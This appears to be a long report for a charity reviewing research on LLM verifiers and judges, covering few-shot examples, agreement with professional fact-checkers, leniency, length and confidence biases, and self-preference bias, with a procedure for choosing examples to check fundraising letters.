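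Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the effect runs in only one direction because the judge already leans towards accepting. Accept examples would then lead it to accept many borderline answers, while reject examples would first have to overcome that bias. The team did not record the probabilities that could confirm this explanation, and their acceptance rates give it little support. With balanced examples, the judge accepted fewer answers than people did in three cases out of four.

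The evidence for the asymmetry comes from one mostly-accept set and one mostly-reject set. The sets contained different questions, and the mostly-accept one also had a different mix of question types. Both datasets used the same sets, so the MSVD-QA result is not fully independent confirmation. Runs with a single example shifted in the same direction, with acceptance rates 5 to 7 points higher when that example was an acceptance, but in those runs the model that wrote the answers also received the example. The judge was also a small model giving yes-or-no verdicts on short answers about videos, so a frontier model grading letters on five levels may not shift by 30 points.

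The warning still matters to a charity, because the easiest set of examples to assemble is one labelled mostly "accept". A charity's archive consists of letters it was happy to send. Drawing examples at random from new letters would not help much. If 80% of the new letters are acceptable, a random four will include at least three acceptable ones 82% of the time.

The acceptance rate can also depend heavily on which examples are drawn. On the full NExT-QA test set, with one example in the prompt, the judge's acceptance rate ranged from 53.1% to 71.2% across five draws, a spread of 18 points. Some of that spread came from the generator, which saw the example too. A team that had tried only the draw with the highest rate would have reported a gain of 16 points over using no examples. The average gain was 5.9 points, which could be chance. With four examples, the spread was about 4 points, excluding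 the mostly-accept set.

### Fact verifiers become stricter

Research on fact-checking has found clearer benefits. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 12 general-purpose models whether a document supported a claim, using 1,590 claims with clear answers from 14 benchmarks. Nine worked examples improved the results of every model but one. Macro F1, which averages the F1 for supported and unsupported claims, rose from 83.3 to 87.3 for GPT-4o and from 67.2 to 73.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of examples hardly mattered for GPT-4o, which scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine.

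However, each of these sets had three supported claims and six that the document contradicted or did not support, and that balance may account for part of the improvement. Seo and colleagues also collected 159 claims whose correct label is debatable, such as a claim of 1,000 where the document has 1,000.3. A charity would call this kind of claim a liberty. GPT-4o accepted 135 of them without examples and 98 with examples.

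Without examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already far stricter than the other models, accepting only 89 of the debatable claims. With examples, it accepted 62 and was the only model to do worse on the clear claims. These results are consistent with the examples pushing every model towards rejection, which helps a lenient verifier and harms a strict one.

The higher scores do not prove that the models learned a better standard. Macro F1 depends on a verifier's threshold for acceptance, so AUC would have been a better test of learning. The prompts with and without examples also used separate templates, so the wording may have contributed. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with Ahmad and colleagues' finding that examples labelled mostly "reject" do not change a judge's acceptance rate. A developer can't assume the effect will always go in the same direction.

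### Learning and shifting on graded scales

Graded scales give better evidence, because some researchers have measured ranking and exact grades separately. *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) had models grade texts by reading level. One example per level raised the average rank correlation from 0.603 to 0.646. Further examples did not improve the ranking, but the models kept getting better at identifying the exact level. It therefore seems that the first example at each level improved the models' ability to tell which texts are harder to read, and that later ones mostly adjusted how they used the scale.

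The first example added 0.080 to the rank correlation when models gave a score directly, but only 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning. Exact accuracy improved nearly as much with reasoning as without it. For a current reasoning model, then, examples may do more to set the scale than to improve the ranking. They may even harm the ranking of long texts. On the collection with the longest documents, every added example lowered the rank correlation, from 0.797 with none to 0.751 with the most. The same may happen with a two-page letter and its source record, which also make a long prompt.

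*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares giving a judge human-rated examples with rescaling its scores. On community-health rubrics, a judge that saw the examples reached a correlation of 0.184 with human ratings. Fitting a straight line from a judge's scores to human ratings never did as well, and with fewer than about 40 to 80 ratings it made the correlation worse. The examples therefore did more than shift the scale, but 0.184 is a weak correlation, so the judge learned only a small part of the human standard.

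Examples can also replace one bias with another. In the exam-grading experiments of *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), two worked answers per question reduced Gemini Flash-Lite's average error from 3.34 points to 3.03. But its average signed error, in which overmarking and undermarking cancel out, went from −1.78 to +1.09. Another model had scored the worked answers, so they could convey a human standard only as far as that model's scoring matched it. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a cheaper method, in which the judge scores one example itself and its prompt for grading other answers then includes that score. This might make its grades more consistent with one another, but it can't supply a standard that the judge lacks.

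The most recent models still benefit from examples on some scales. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, and reports results for 18 models with and without five random examples. On a five-level scale for the intensity of loneliness in a text, examples brought all 11 text models closer to the human labels. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra replaced one of three annotators, agreement within the panel was 0.32 without examples and 0.59 with them, compared with 0.90 for three people. No model passed the test.

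The results were less consistent when the models rated how persuasive a text was. Examples raised agreement for seven of the 11 models, lowered it for two and left two unchanged. The best panel that included a model reached an agreement of 0.27, compared with 0.31 for people alone. Across all 20 datasets, models passed the test slightly less often with examples (35.3% of cases) than without them (37.3%). Adding five random examples does not reliably bring models to human-level grading, even if it helps on a particular scale.

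### How many examples, and in what order

A few examples usually provide most of the benefit. Omar and colleagues varied the number of random examples from zero to 15 on five datasets and found little change beyond three to five. Only four pass-or-fail results changed after the fifth example. But results on a dataset of ironic remarks were more sensitive to the number of examples, and two Gemini models kept improving up to 15 examples when rating the quality of recorded speech.

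The range of grades the examples cover may matter more than the number of examples. *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026) tested Llama models on scoring interview answers, which they tended to overrate. Giving one low, one medium and one high example raised weighted kappa, an agreement measure that penalises large disagreements more heavily, from 0.215 to 0.363 on one question. Sets with only high or only low examples did worse, because high examples reinforced the overrating and low examples left the model unable to tell the better answers apart.

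Examples at both ends of the scale may also counter LLM judges' tendency to avoid extreme scores and bunch their grades towards the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found this tendency. On the five-grade scale for liberties, a verifier with this tendency would give an invented death toll a 4 instead of a 5.

The last example before the text being scored can have too much influence. In the interview study, models given four or five examples drifted towards the score of the final one. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that guessed the grade of each example essay and then saw the correct one. When the researchers picked examples similar to the essay being graded, very good or very bad ones skewed the grades towards those of the most recent texts. A fixed set of one perfect,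 one average and one failed essay gave a steadier range of grades.

Order still affects recent models in other tasks. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models 2,000 short items and asked which of two categories was more common. Reordering the items changed every model's accuracy by at least 40 percentage points. The items were unlabelled material to count rather than worked examples, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a verifier with six demonstrations. The models generally did best when items from the more common category came first, whereas the graders gave too much weight to what came last, so a developer can't assume that any one position is safe for an important example.

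### Where examples did not suffice

Examples can help only if they contain a pattern that holds for the next case. In the property-listing study, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a home buyer's first few choices between pairs of listings, along with the buyer's comments, and asked it to predict the rest. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it beat guessing for 79.2% of buyers. Wu and colleagues judged this too inaccurate to replace people.

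More than half of the errors (56.1%) had no explainable pattern. In others, the model favoured the longer description, or the buyer called two descriptions equally good and then voted confidently for one. Some buyers contradicted preferences they had stated earlier, and a model can't learn from examples a rule that the buyer doesn't follow. An invented statistic is easier to learn to detect, because experts with the source record should agree about it. Loose wording such as "nearly a fifth" is harder to judge than an invented statistic but easier than a buyer's preference, since experts may agree that the phrase is generous but not on whether to reject it.

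An overall average can also hide harm to one kind of verdict. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) tested four small models that checked AI systems for compliance with several criteria, with five annotated examples for each criterion. Agreement with the reference labels rose by 5 to 12 points for three models and stayed flat for the fourth, which gained 44 points on one criterion but lost 30 on another. The study had only 44 usable cases, so the exact figures are uncertain. A charity should still score its checker separately on invented facts, changed figures and missing caveats, in case the examples improve its verdicts on one and worsen them on another.

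Clarifying the rubric may not be a substitute for labelled examples. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most, without using human labels. On a set of summaries, this did not detectably change the judges' agreement with expert ratings (rank correlation changed by −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Judges can agree with each other on an interpretation of a rubric that the experts do not share. A charity that wants its verifier to match its own experts' judgments will need to collect their labels, whether it uses them in the prompt or only to set the pass mark.

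### Choosing examples for persuasive text

No study has tested a full procedure for choosing examples of persuasive text. The procedure below combines the findings on other tasks with the five-grade scale for liberties. It assumes that the charity rejects anything graded 3 or worse.

1. Set aside about 24 labelled texts for the prompt and use them for nothing else. This is within hamel.dev's suggested 10 to 20% of a collection of 200, and it is enough for four separate draws of six.

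2. Include every grade in each draw, plus a second example of grade 2. That makes three acceptable texts and three faulty ones. The balance should not copy the charity's real fault rate, because a prompt in which 80% of the examples pass could make the verifier lenient.

3. Choose some cases close to the line between grades 2 and 3, and put the expert's reason beside each grade. A verifier that sees only a flawless text and an outrageous lie has to guess where the line falls. At least one example should be a whole letter in which every sentence is accurate but the conclusion is misleading.

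4. Make the false passages as well written as the true ones. If every faulty example is clumsy, the verifier may learn to mark down clumsy prose. Pairs of passages that differ in a single fact are especially useful, since style can't explain their different grades.

5. Shuffle the order between runs, and make sure that the same grade does not always come last.

6. Run all four draws on the development texts, and report the average and the spread. Ahmad and colleagues recommend at least four draws. If the budget allows, the charity can also average the grades from several draws for each real letter, which reduces the influence of any one set of examples.

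7. Run the verifier without examples as well, and again with the grades shuffled among the examples. If the shuffled grades work just as well, the verifier isn't learning the experts' standard from them. If the real examples change the share of letters flagged but not the AUC, the charity can leave them out and move the pass mark instead.

8. Score the chosen version once on the test set, with separate results for each type of fault. Any later change to the examples calls for a new measurement, because the error rates belong to the model and its prompt together.

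Error rates measured with one set of examples can give badly wrong estimates when the examples change. On NExT-QA, the judge rejected 14% of the answers when given mostly-accept examples. If the correction formula is applied to that figure using the sensitivity and specificity measured under mostly-reject examples, the estimated fault rate is −35%, whereas people had rejected 43.5% of the answers.

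## How closely verifiers agree with professional fact-checkers

Collecting expert labels is expensive. If a verifier agreed with professional fact-checkers about as closely as they agree with one another, a charity could use it for some of the fact-checkers' work. Two large studies of political persuasion relied on a verifier's scores, and both justified this with a comparison that found high agreement between a verifier and professionals. Other researchers have found much less agreement, especially on claims that fact-checkers had picked out as worth checking.

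### Two fact-checkers and 198 chatbot messages

Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers and gave them 198 chatbot messages. The fact-checkers counted the checkable claims in each message and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged the two fact-checkers' scores for each message and compared the averages with GPT-4o's scores. The correlation was 0.84 for accuracy (95% interval 0.79 to 0.88) and 0.87 for the number of claims (0.84 to 0.90).

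All 198 messages came from one generator, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The verifier's scores put the share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower for the March 2025 version, but the fact-checkers saw none of that version's messages. If the verifier is better at spotting one model's errors than another's, comparisons between models will be wrong, and a check on one model's messages can't detect this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr later used the same verifier on a much newer generator, which the check doesn't cover either.

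The choice of messages also raised the correlations. Hackenburg and colleagues picked messages whose accuracy was spread evenly from 0 to 100 and whose claim counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10. In ordinary output, the average claim scored 77 and the average message had fewer than one claim. Two raters will easily agree that a message scoring 90 is more accurate than one scoring 10, but they may well disagree about an 80 and a 90. If the verifier's errors stay the same size, the correlation in ordinary output is

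ordinary correlation = r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here r is the correlation in the selected sample, and u is the standard deviation of ordinary scores divided by that of the selected ones. If u were 0.5, a correlation of 0.84 would fall to 0.61. That value of u is only an illustration, but real scores can be tightly bunched. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 70% of claims scored 90 or more.

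Spreading the sample out made sense because a random 198 messages would have included few that were badly wrong, making it a poor test of whether the verifier recognises them. The result is good evidence that the verifier can tell very inaccurate messages from accurate ones, but weaker evidence that it can make finer distinctions.

The correlation of 0.84 is also for scores of whole messages, not individual claims. If a message contains one true claim and one false one, and the verifier swaps their ratings, its average for the message is still right. This doesn't affect a comparison of generators, but an editor who trusted the verifier would delete the true claim.

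### Three fact-checkers and 207 news articles

Lin and colleagues tested their verifier on news articles instead of chatbot messages. They used 207 articles that a Facebook algorithm had flagged for checking, taken from a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues. Three professional fact-checkers had rated each article on seven questions, including whether the event it described had happened and whether it was unbiased. Sonar Pro, a search-enabled model from Perplexity, rated each article three times, with nearly identical results. Its average rating correlated at 0.79 with the fact-checkers' average rating, while the fact-checkers' individual ratings correlated with one another at only 0.62.

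Comparing these two figures flatters the model. Averaging three people's ratings cancels out some of their individual errors, so almost any competent rater will agree better with the average than with one person. When the three fact-checkers correlate at 0.62 with one another, the relationship is

correlation with the average = 3 × correlation with one fact-checker / √(3 + 6 × 0.62)

Lin and colleagues also report that the model's correlation with individual fact-checkers averaged 0.69. Applied to this figure, the formula gives a correlation of 0.80 with the three fact-checkers' average, close to the 0.79 they found. A fourth professional who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed among themselves would have had a correlation of 0.72 with that average.

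| | With one fact-checker | With the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Another fact-checker | 0.62 | 0.72 (calculated) |
| Sonar Pro | 0.69 | 0.79 |

The model is ahead in both columns, but by 0.07 instead of 0.17. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 30 responses about historical events. Its LLM judges' majority verdict agreed with the majority verdict of five people at 0.724, while the people agreed with one another at 0.560. The paper concludes that the judges are at least as consistent as human annotators. But the majority verdict of five people is more stable than any one member's verdict, so some of that gap would appear even if the judges were no better than a sixth person.

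Sonar Pro did much better on articles where the fact-checkers agreed than on those where they didn't. Lin and colleagues tested how well its ratings separated articles that most of the three fact-checkers called true from all the others. The AUC was 0.97 on the 114 articles where all three agreed and 0.79 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.89) on the other 93. At 0.79, the model would wrongly order a random pair, one labelled true and one not, about one time in five. Some of the drop is unavoidable, because a label based on a two-to-one vote may be wrong. Still, the fact-checkers disagreed on 45% of the articles, and a charity would most want a reliable second opinion on those.

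A news article is also easier to check than a chatbot's statement. It comes from an outlet with a reputation, and these articles were at least several years old, so the model's web search may have found published fact-checks of the same stories. A sentence that a chatbot has just written about a candidate has neither advantage, and it may not even be a checkable claim. In the published reviews of the manuscript, then called *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee asked whether the statement that Trump had managed the COVID response effectively was a factual claim or a subjective argument that nobody can fact-check.

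The validation may not apply to the verifier that scored the chatbots. It tested Sonar Pro, but elsewhere in the same supplement Lin and colleagues say that Sonar Huge 128k-online checked the statements. The two models may perform similarly, since they come from the same company and both search the web, but a correlation measured on Sonar Pro does not validate Sonar Huge.

The check for political bias used real chatbot statements and a crowd of 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. About 20 people rated each of the 80 assessments. Their average agreement was 4.37 on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5, and the lowest average for any assessment was 3.63, which is mild support. Allen and colleagues found that politically balanced groups of laypeople agreed with fact-checkers as much as the fact-checkers agreed with one another, which is better evidence for using crowds.

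### Claims that journalists chose to check

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates political claims on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 to reproduce its verdicts on more than 6,000 claims. Standard models relying only on their training had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3. Built-in reasoning did not help consistently. The models that improved with it gained only 0.06 on average, and one lost 0.03.

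Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, to between 0.6 and 0.8, but Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a page. Hackenburg and colleagues used the search-enabled GPT-4o as their verifier, so its large gain is encouraging. However, 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim, so it may have looked up those verdicts instead of working them out.

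DeVerna and colleagues also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and the best score rose to 0.90. They conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by their ability to reason about it. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the first three results 96% of the time, so a model could do well just by copying the verdict. Models can evidently use a published verdict, but a model checking new text, such as a charity's letter, won't have one.

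The low scores without search are partly due to the rating scale. Under macro F1, calling a "mostly true" claim "true" is as wrong as calling it "false", while a correlation gives credit for near misses. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a GPT-3 model was right nearly 70% of the time when the labels were reduced to true and false. PolitiFact's journalists also choose claims that people dispute, whereas a chatbot's message may contain many uncontroversial figures. The same verifier could therefore score well in one study and poorly in the other.

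Verifiers still make many errors when the verdicts are reduced to true and false. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) tested five models without web search on 61,514 claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated, in 30 languages. The models could decline to give a verdict, and the paper's accuracy figures cover only the claims on which they gave one. The last column of the table below multiplies each model's accuracy by the share of claims on which it gave a verdict, which gives the share of all claims it judged correctly.

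| Model | Gave a verdict | Correct when it gave one | Correct out of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 73.3% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 63.8% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.4% | 54.6% | 40.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.3% | 53.4% | 33.8% |

GPT-4o was the most accurate when it answered, but it gave the correct verdict on fewer claims overall than GPT-3.5 or the smallest model in the test. A charity may find this acceptable, because an editor can look up the claims GPT-4o declined to judge. However, more than a quarter of the verdicts it did give were wrong.

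All five models did worse on claims stated as facts (64.8% correct for GPT-4o) than on claims expressed as opinions (78.8%). For GPT-3.5, the gap remained after Saju and colleagues adjusted for language, the age of the claim and the fact-checkers' verdict. They suggest that the models judge by tone and plausibility, which help less with a specific factual statement. If so, the models would probably be less reliable at checking fundraising letters, which depend on specific figures.

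The division into facts and opinions is questionable, though. GPT-3.5 sorted the claims and classed 60% as opinions, a surprisingly high share for statements that fact-checkers had considered worth checking. The researchers did accept 48 of the 50 labels they reviewed.

### Agreement with newer models

Current models are much more capable, but they may still agree with fact-checkers less often than fact-checkers agree with one another. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) studied 1.67 million requests that users of the social network X made to two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%. The fact-checkers agreed with one another significantly more often, 64.0% of the time.

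Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly rather than through X had rates that did not differ significantly from the human rate. This suggests that a model's setup can matter as much as the model itself. However, a sample of 100 posts could easily miss a real gap of several points, so it does not show that those versions were as good as a person. The two chatbots agreed on only 52.6% of the posts that both had rated, and on 13.6% one rated the post true and the other rated it false.

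A verifier can disagree with people because it applies a rule more strictly. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast with human annotators who judged whether sources supported the claims made by AI search tools. The models agreed with one annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of 102 claims, while two annotators agreed with each other on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted, which the paper attributes to the model's stricter use of a category for overstated claims. The malaria letter's "nearly a fifth" would be similar. A charity could want either standard, so it should read the disagreements before deciding that the verifier made the mistake.

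A model can reach a correct verdict for reasons an expert would not give. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) includes a test on ten false scientific claims from 2025 and 2026. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the open model Qwen3-32B each rejected most of the claims, but only 64.7% of GPT-5's reasoning matched that of people, compared with 27.8% for Claude and 11.8% for Qwen. Reasoning that differs from a person's may still be valid. The test also contained no true claims, so a model that rejected everything would have had a perfect score on verdicts. Still, the result shows that a charity can't assume a model's explanation is right because its verdict is, and an editor needs the explanation to correct the letter.

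Using several verifiers may not solve the problem, since models can share habits. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), five models and three people assigned descriptive labels to messages. On a scale where 1 means identical labels, the overlap between two people's labels averaged about 0.52, and the overlap between a model's and a person's averaged 0.30. Pairs of models overlapped by 0.37 to 0.68. These results are a reason not to treat a second model's agreement as a second expert's opinion, although the task was not fact-checking.

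### When the experts are wrong or the claim is ambiguous

A verifier that disagrees with a human label is marked wrong even if the label is incorrect. Seo and colleagues found their 159 debatable claims by using language models to flag suspicious labels in fact-checking benchmarks and then reviewing the cases themselves. They also found 117 mislabelled claims, but only 68 model errors. The debatable and mislabelled claims made up roughly one in six of their collection, which means many apparent verifier errors are caused by problems in the benchmarks.

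*DeepFact* (2026), which presents a verifier for long AI-written research reports, describes the same problem. On one benchmark, the verifier's verdicts differed from 90 of 200 labels, and 14 of those 90 sentences were hedges, generic advice or other text that should not have been labeled for factual accuracy. In another set of 36 disagreements, the researchers attributed 32 to doubtful labels or ambiguous claims.

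Researchers can make a verifier look too accurate if they re-examine only the cases where it disagrees with the fact-checkers' label. Every label they change in the verifier's favour raises its score, and they never find the cases where both made the same mistake. The people who built the verifier may also be inclined to side with it. A fairer review would include a random sample of the agreements and hide which verdict came from the verifier.

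When faults are rare, a few wrong labels can badly distort the measured sensitivity. Suppose that 40 of a charity's 200 letters are faulty, and that its expert misses 2 of them and wrongly marks 8 acceptable letters as faulty, so that only 5% of the labels are wrong. A perfect verifier would flag only 38 of the 46 letters the expert marked faulty, for a measured sensitivity of 0.83. Using that figure in the correction formula would wrongly attribute the expert's mistakes to the verifier.

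Having a second expert label the same letters would expose many of these mistakes, but experts may also disagree for good reasons. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a pilot study in which annotators decided whether claims were factual. They agreed on 73% of the arts and humanities claims, but kappa was only 0.06. Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, because one label was so common. When experts in a field agree so little beyond chance, they barely have a shared standard that a verifier could meaningfully match.

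Shared evidence can also create agreement. In the same study, the automatic checker VeriScore agreed with the human annotators on 69% of claims, with a kappa of 0.27. The annotators had used VeriScore's own search results as their main reference, and the paper warns that this may have raised the agreement. If a charity wants an independent test, its experts should find their own evidence, or at least work from the full source record rather than passages the verifier selected.

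### Can the verifier take an expert's place?

Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test to decide whether a model can replace one human annotator. It compares a panel of people with a panel in which the model replaces one person. Each text needs at least three human labels, though different people may label different texts.

1. Draw a random sample of texts, allowing repeats, and take three human labels for each.
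2. Measure how well the labels agree, normally with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement.
3. Replace one randomly chosen label for each text with the model's label, and measure agreement again.
4. Calculate the change in agreement and add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human agreement).
5. Repeat this 300 times. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

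If agreement among the charity's experts is 0.70, the margin is 0.03, so agreement on the mixed panel would have to stay above about 0.67. The model passes only if there is enough evidence of this, so a small sample makes passing harder. In the comparison with Grok, by contrast, a small sample made it easier to find no significant difference.

The figures from Lin and colleagues allow a rough version of the same comparison. The three pairs of human fact-checkers had an average correlation of 0.62. If Sonar Pro replaced one of them, the average would rise to (0.62 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.67. On those news articles, then, the model would be a good third member of the panel. (Correlation ignores differences in harshness, which alpha would count against it.)

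Omar and colleagues tested 18 models across 20 datasets and found that they passed in 71 of 201 cases with a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. Choosing the best of up to five prompting methods for each case raised this to 95, although more attempts also mean more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered most. When the task was to rate how persuasive a text was, human agreement was 0.31, so a mixed panel needed about 0.24 to pass. With the step-by-step prompt, the 11 text models reached only 0.01 to 0.18. When the task was to judge whether one statement follows from another, which is closer to a verifier's job, human agreement was 0.28 and the best mixed panel reached 0.32. None of the datasets involved checking the facts in persuasive text.

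Some evidence suggests that models that pass are accurate. On one set of images with known correct answers, people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

But the test measures agreement with one group of people, and it can't detect errors that the model shares with them. If the charity's experts and its verifier both accept an outdated malaria statistic, the verifier still passes. A verifier that passes with one group may also fail with another. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators, but only one passed with every one of the 13 demographic groups. The other three failed with Latinx annotators.

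A pass also means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. If the charity's experts agree less than that about which exaggerations are acceptable, they need a clearer rubric before they test a verifier.

About 100 texts are often enough, so the charity would need at least 300 expert readings. If its verifier passed, it could reasonably replace one of three experts. Replacing all three would be a much bigger step, because the mixed panel in the test still includes two people for every text. Alpha summarises agreement over all the letters, so a verifier could pass while missing the rare letter with an invented death toll. The charity would need to measure separately how often the verifier catches serious faults.

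## Whether the verifier favours confident, long or familiar writing

The charity's verifier misses 30% of faulty letters. The missed letters would do the most harm if they were also the most persuasive, and they might well be, because wording generated to win a reader's agreement may also sway the verifier. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised LLM judges' scores for wrong answers to mathematics problems. General leniency and a preference for long text or text from the judge's own model family can also raise scores.

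### Leniency

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models judge feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with exactly those rates would still be right 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%), but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback, more than any other judge.

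*Judging the Judges* (2024) offers a simple model of leniency. A judge applies the criteria correctly with probability P. Otherwise it ignores them and passes the text with probability L, whether or not the text is good. This gives

specificity = P + (1 − P) × L

sensitivity = P + (1 − P) × (1 − L)

Adding the two equations shows that P is Youden's J. A judge with a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.25 has a P of 0.21 and an L of 0.95. It performs as if it had checked one text in five and passed nearly all the others unread. For the charity's verifier, P is 0.65 and L is 0.86. L is useful because it separates leniency from skill, but real judges don't switch between checking and guessing, and a verifier that ranks texts well but has a lax pass mark could produce the same figures.

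*FACTWASH* (2026) is closer to fundraising than programming feedback is, because it tests whether a judge notices when an AI system rewrites hearsay as fact. The judge had to decide whether a stored note would mislead a later reader. On notes from a real system, it missed 14 of the 20 that a human labeller had flagged. Its explanations show that it often passed a note because the "core fact" was still there. A verifier that reasoned this way about the malaria letter would overlook the word "proven" because the nets do reduce malaria. A larger model missed fewer notes, and wording the question differently might also help.

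### Length and confident wording

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for length bias by padding 23 answers with repetitive lists. GPT-4 preferred the padded answer in 8.7% of cases, and two other models each did so in 91.3%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a generic, harmless string to answers in LLMBar, a benchmark of difficult comparisons between two answers. On their measure, length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, which had 1.7 billion parameters, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Better judges are therefore less biased, though not free of bias. Both studies asked the judge to choose between two answers, so the effect on a verifier that grades one letter at a time could be larger or smaller.

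Confident wording has a less obvious effect. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword claims from scientific papers while trying to keep their meaning. Eleven open models then judged whether a table or figure supported each claim. The researchers ran each model ten times per claim to estimate the probability that it would answer "supported". The table shows the average change in that probability across the 11 models.

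| Rewording | Claims the evidence supports | Claims the evidence refutes |
|---|---|---|
| More convincing to reviewers | −2.5 points | −0.6 points |
| More cautious | +4.2 points | +5.9 points |

Convincing wording made these verifiers slightly less likely to accept true claims and did not make them more likely to accept false ones. Cautious wording made them more likely to accept both. This is partly reasonable, because "approximately 46.6%" is compatible with more evidence than exactly 46.6%. But a hedge can also help a false claim pass, so the charity could miss errors if it looked only for bold ones. The changes were small, and most models' accuracy did not fall detectably, though more convincing wording lowered F1 by 2.6 points for one of the larger models and by 3.4 for another.

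These models were given the evidence and checked one claim at a time, which probably limited the influence of style. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also found that biases affected judges less on factual questions than on questions of preference, where the answers were closer in quality. If the same holds for letters, biases will affect a verifier's grades for tone or overall soundness more than its check of a percentage.

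### Text from the same model family

A model family is a group of models from one developer, usually with similar designs and training data. If a judge gives its own family high scores, it may be biased, or the family may write better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated these explanations by having four families judge one another's answers in 9,312 comparisons. No model judged its own answers.

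Compared with the three other judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 0.076 in average support, where 1 means winning every comparison. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers 0.620, and the other judges gave them 0.544. The Yi judge gave Yi answers 0.497, and the other judges gave them 0.421. Each judge's scores alone would suggest a strong bias for Qwen and none for Yi, because the Qwen judge gave the other families 0.460 and the Yi judge gave them 0.501. Those scores don't account for the other judges also rating Qwen highly and Yi poorly. Across the four families, the advantage ranged from 0.034 to 0.084.

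*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes another way to allow for quality, by comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of the same answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) also adjusts for quality and finds that GPT and Claude judges favour their own families. Newer models show the effect too. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to call a reply from their own family unacceptable. The analysis adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed.

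Judges can still favour their own output when they are given detailed criteria. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models give separate pass-or-fail verdicts on criteria that a computer could check. For each judge, they divided the rate at which it wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. On programming tasks, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. GPT-5's ratio is probably so high partly because it was 97% accurate overall and so rarely passed other models' failures. On a test of following instructions, most ratios were between 1.0 and 1.5, and only two were clearly above 1. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of about 4 points out of 100, while two Llama models were harder on themselves than on others.

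Researchers disagree about why judges favour text from their own model or model family. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict their own family's text more easily, giving each token about twice the probability on average. Adjusting for this predictability cut their preference for it by 61%. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to length and to a judge's ability to recognise its own text than to predictability.

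### Shared false beliefs

A verifier from the generator's family can also miss an error because it learned the same error in training. Suppose a model learned that a treated bed net lasts ten years, when it lasts about three. As the generator, it may add "each net protects a family for a decade" to the malaria letter. A second copy of the model, with a new prompt and none of the context from writing the letter, will probably rate the sentence as plausible, because the error is in the weights that both copies share.

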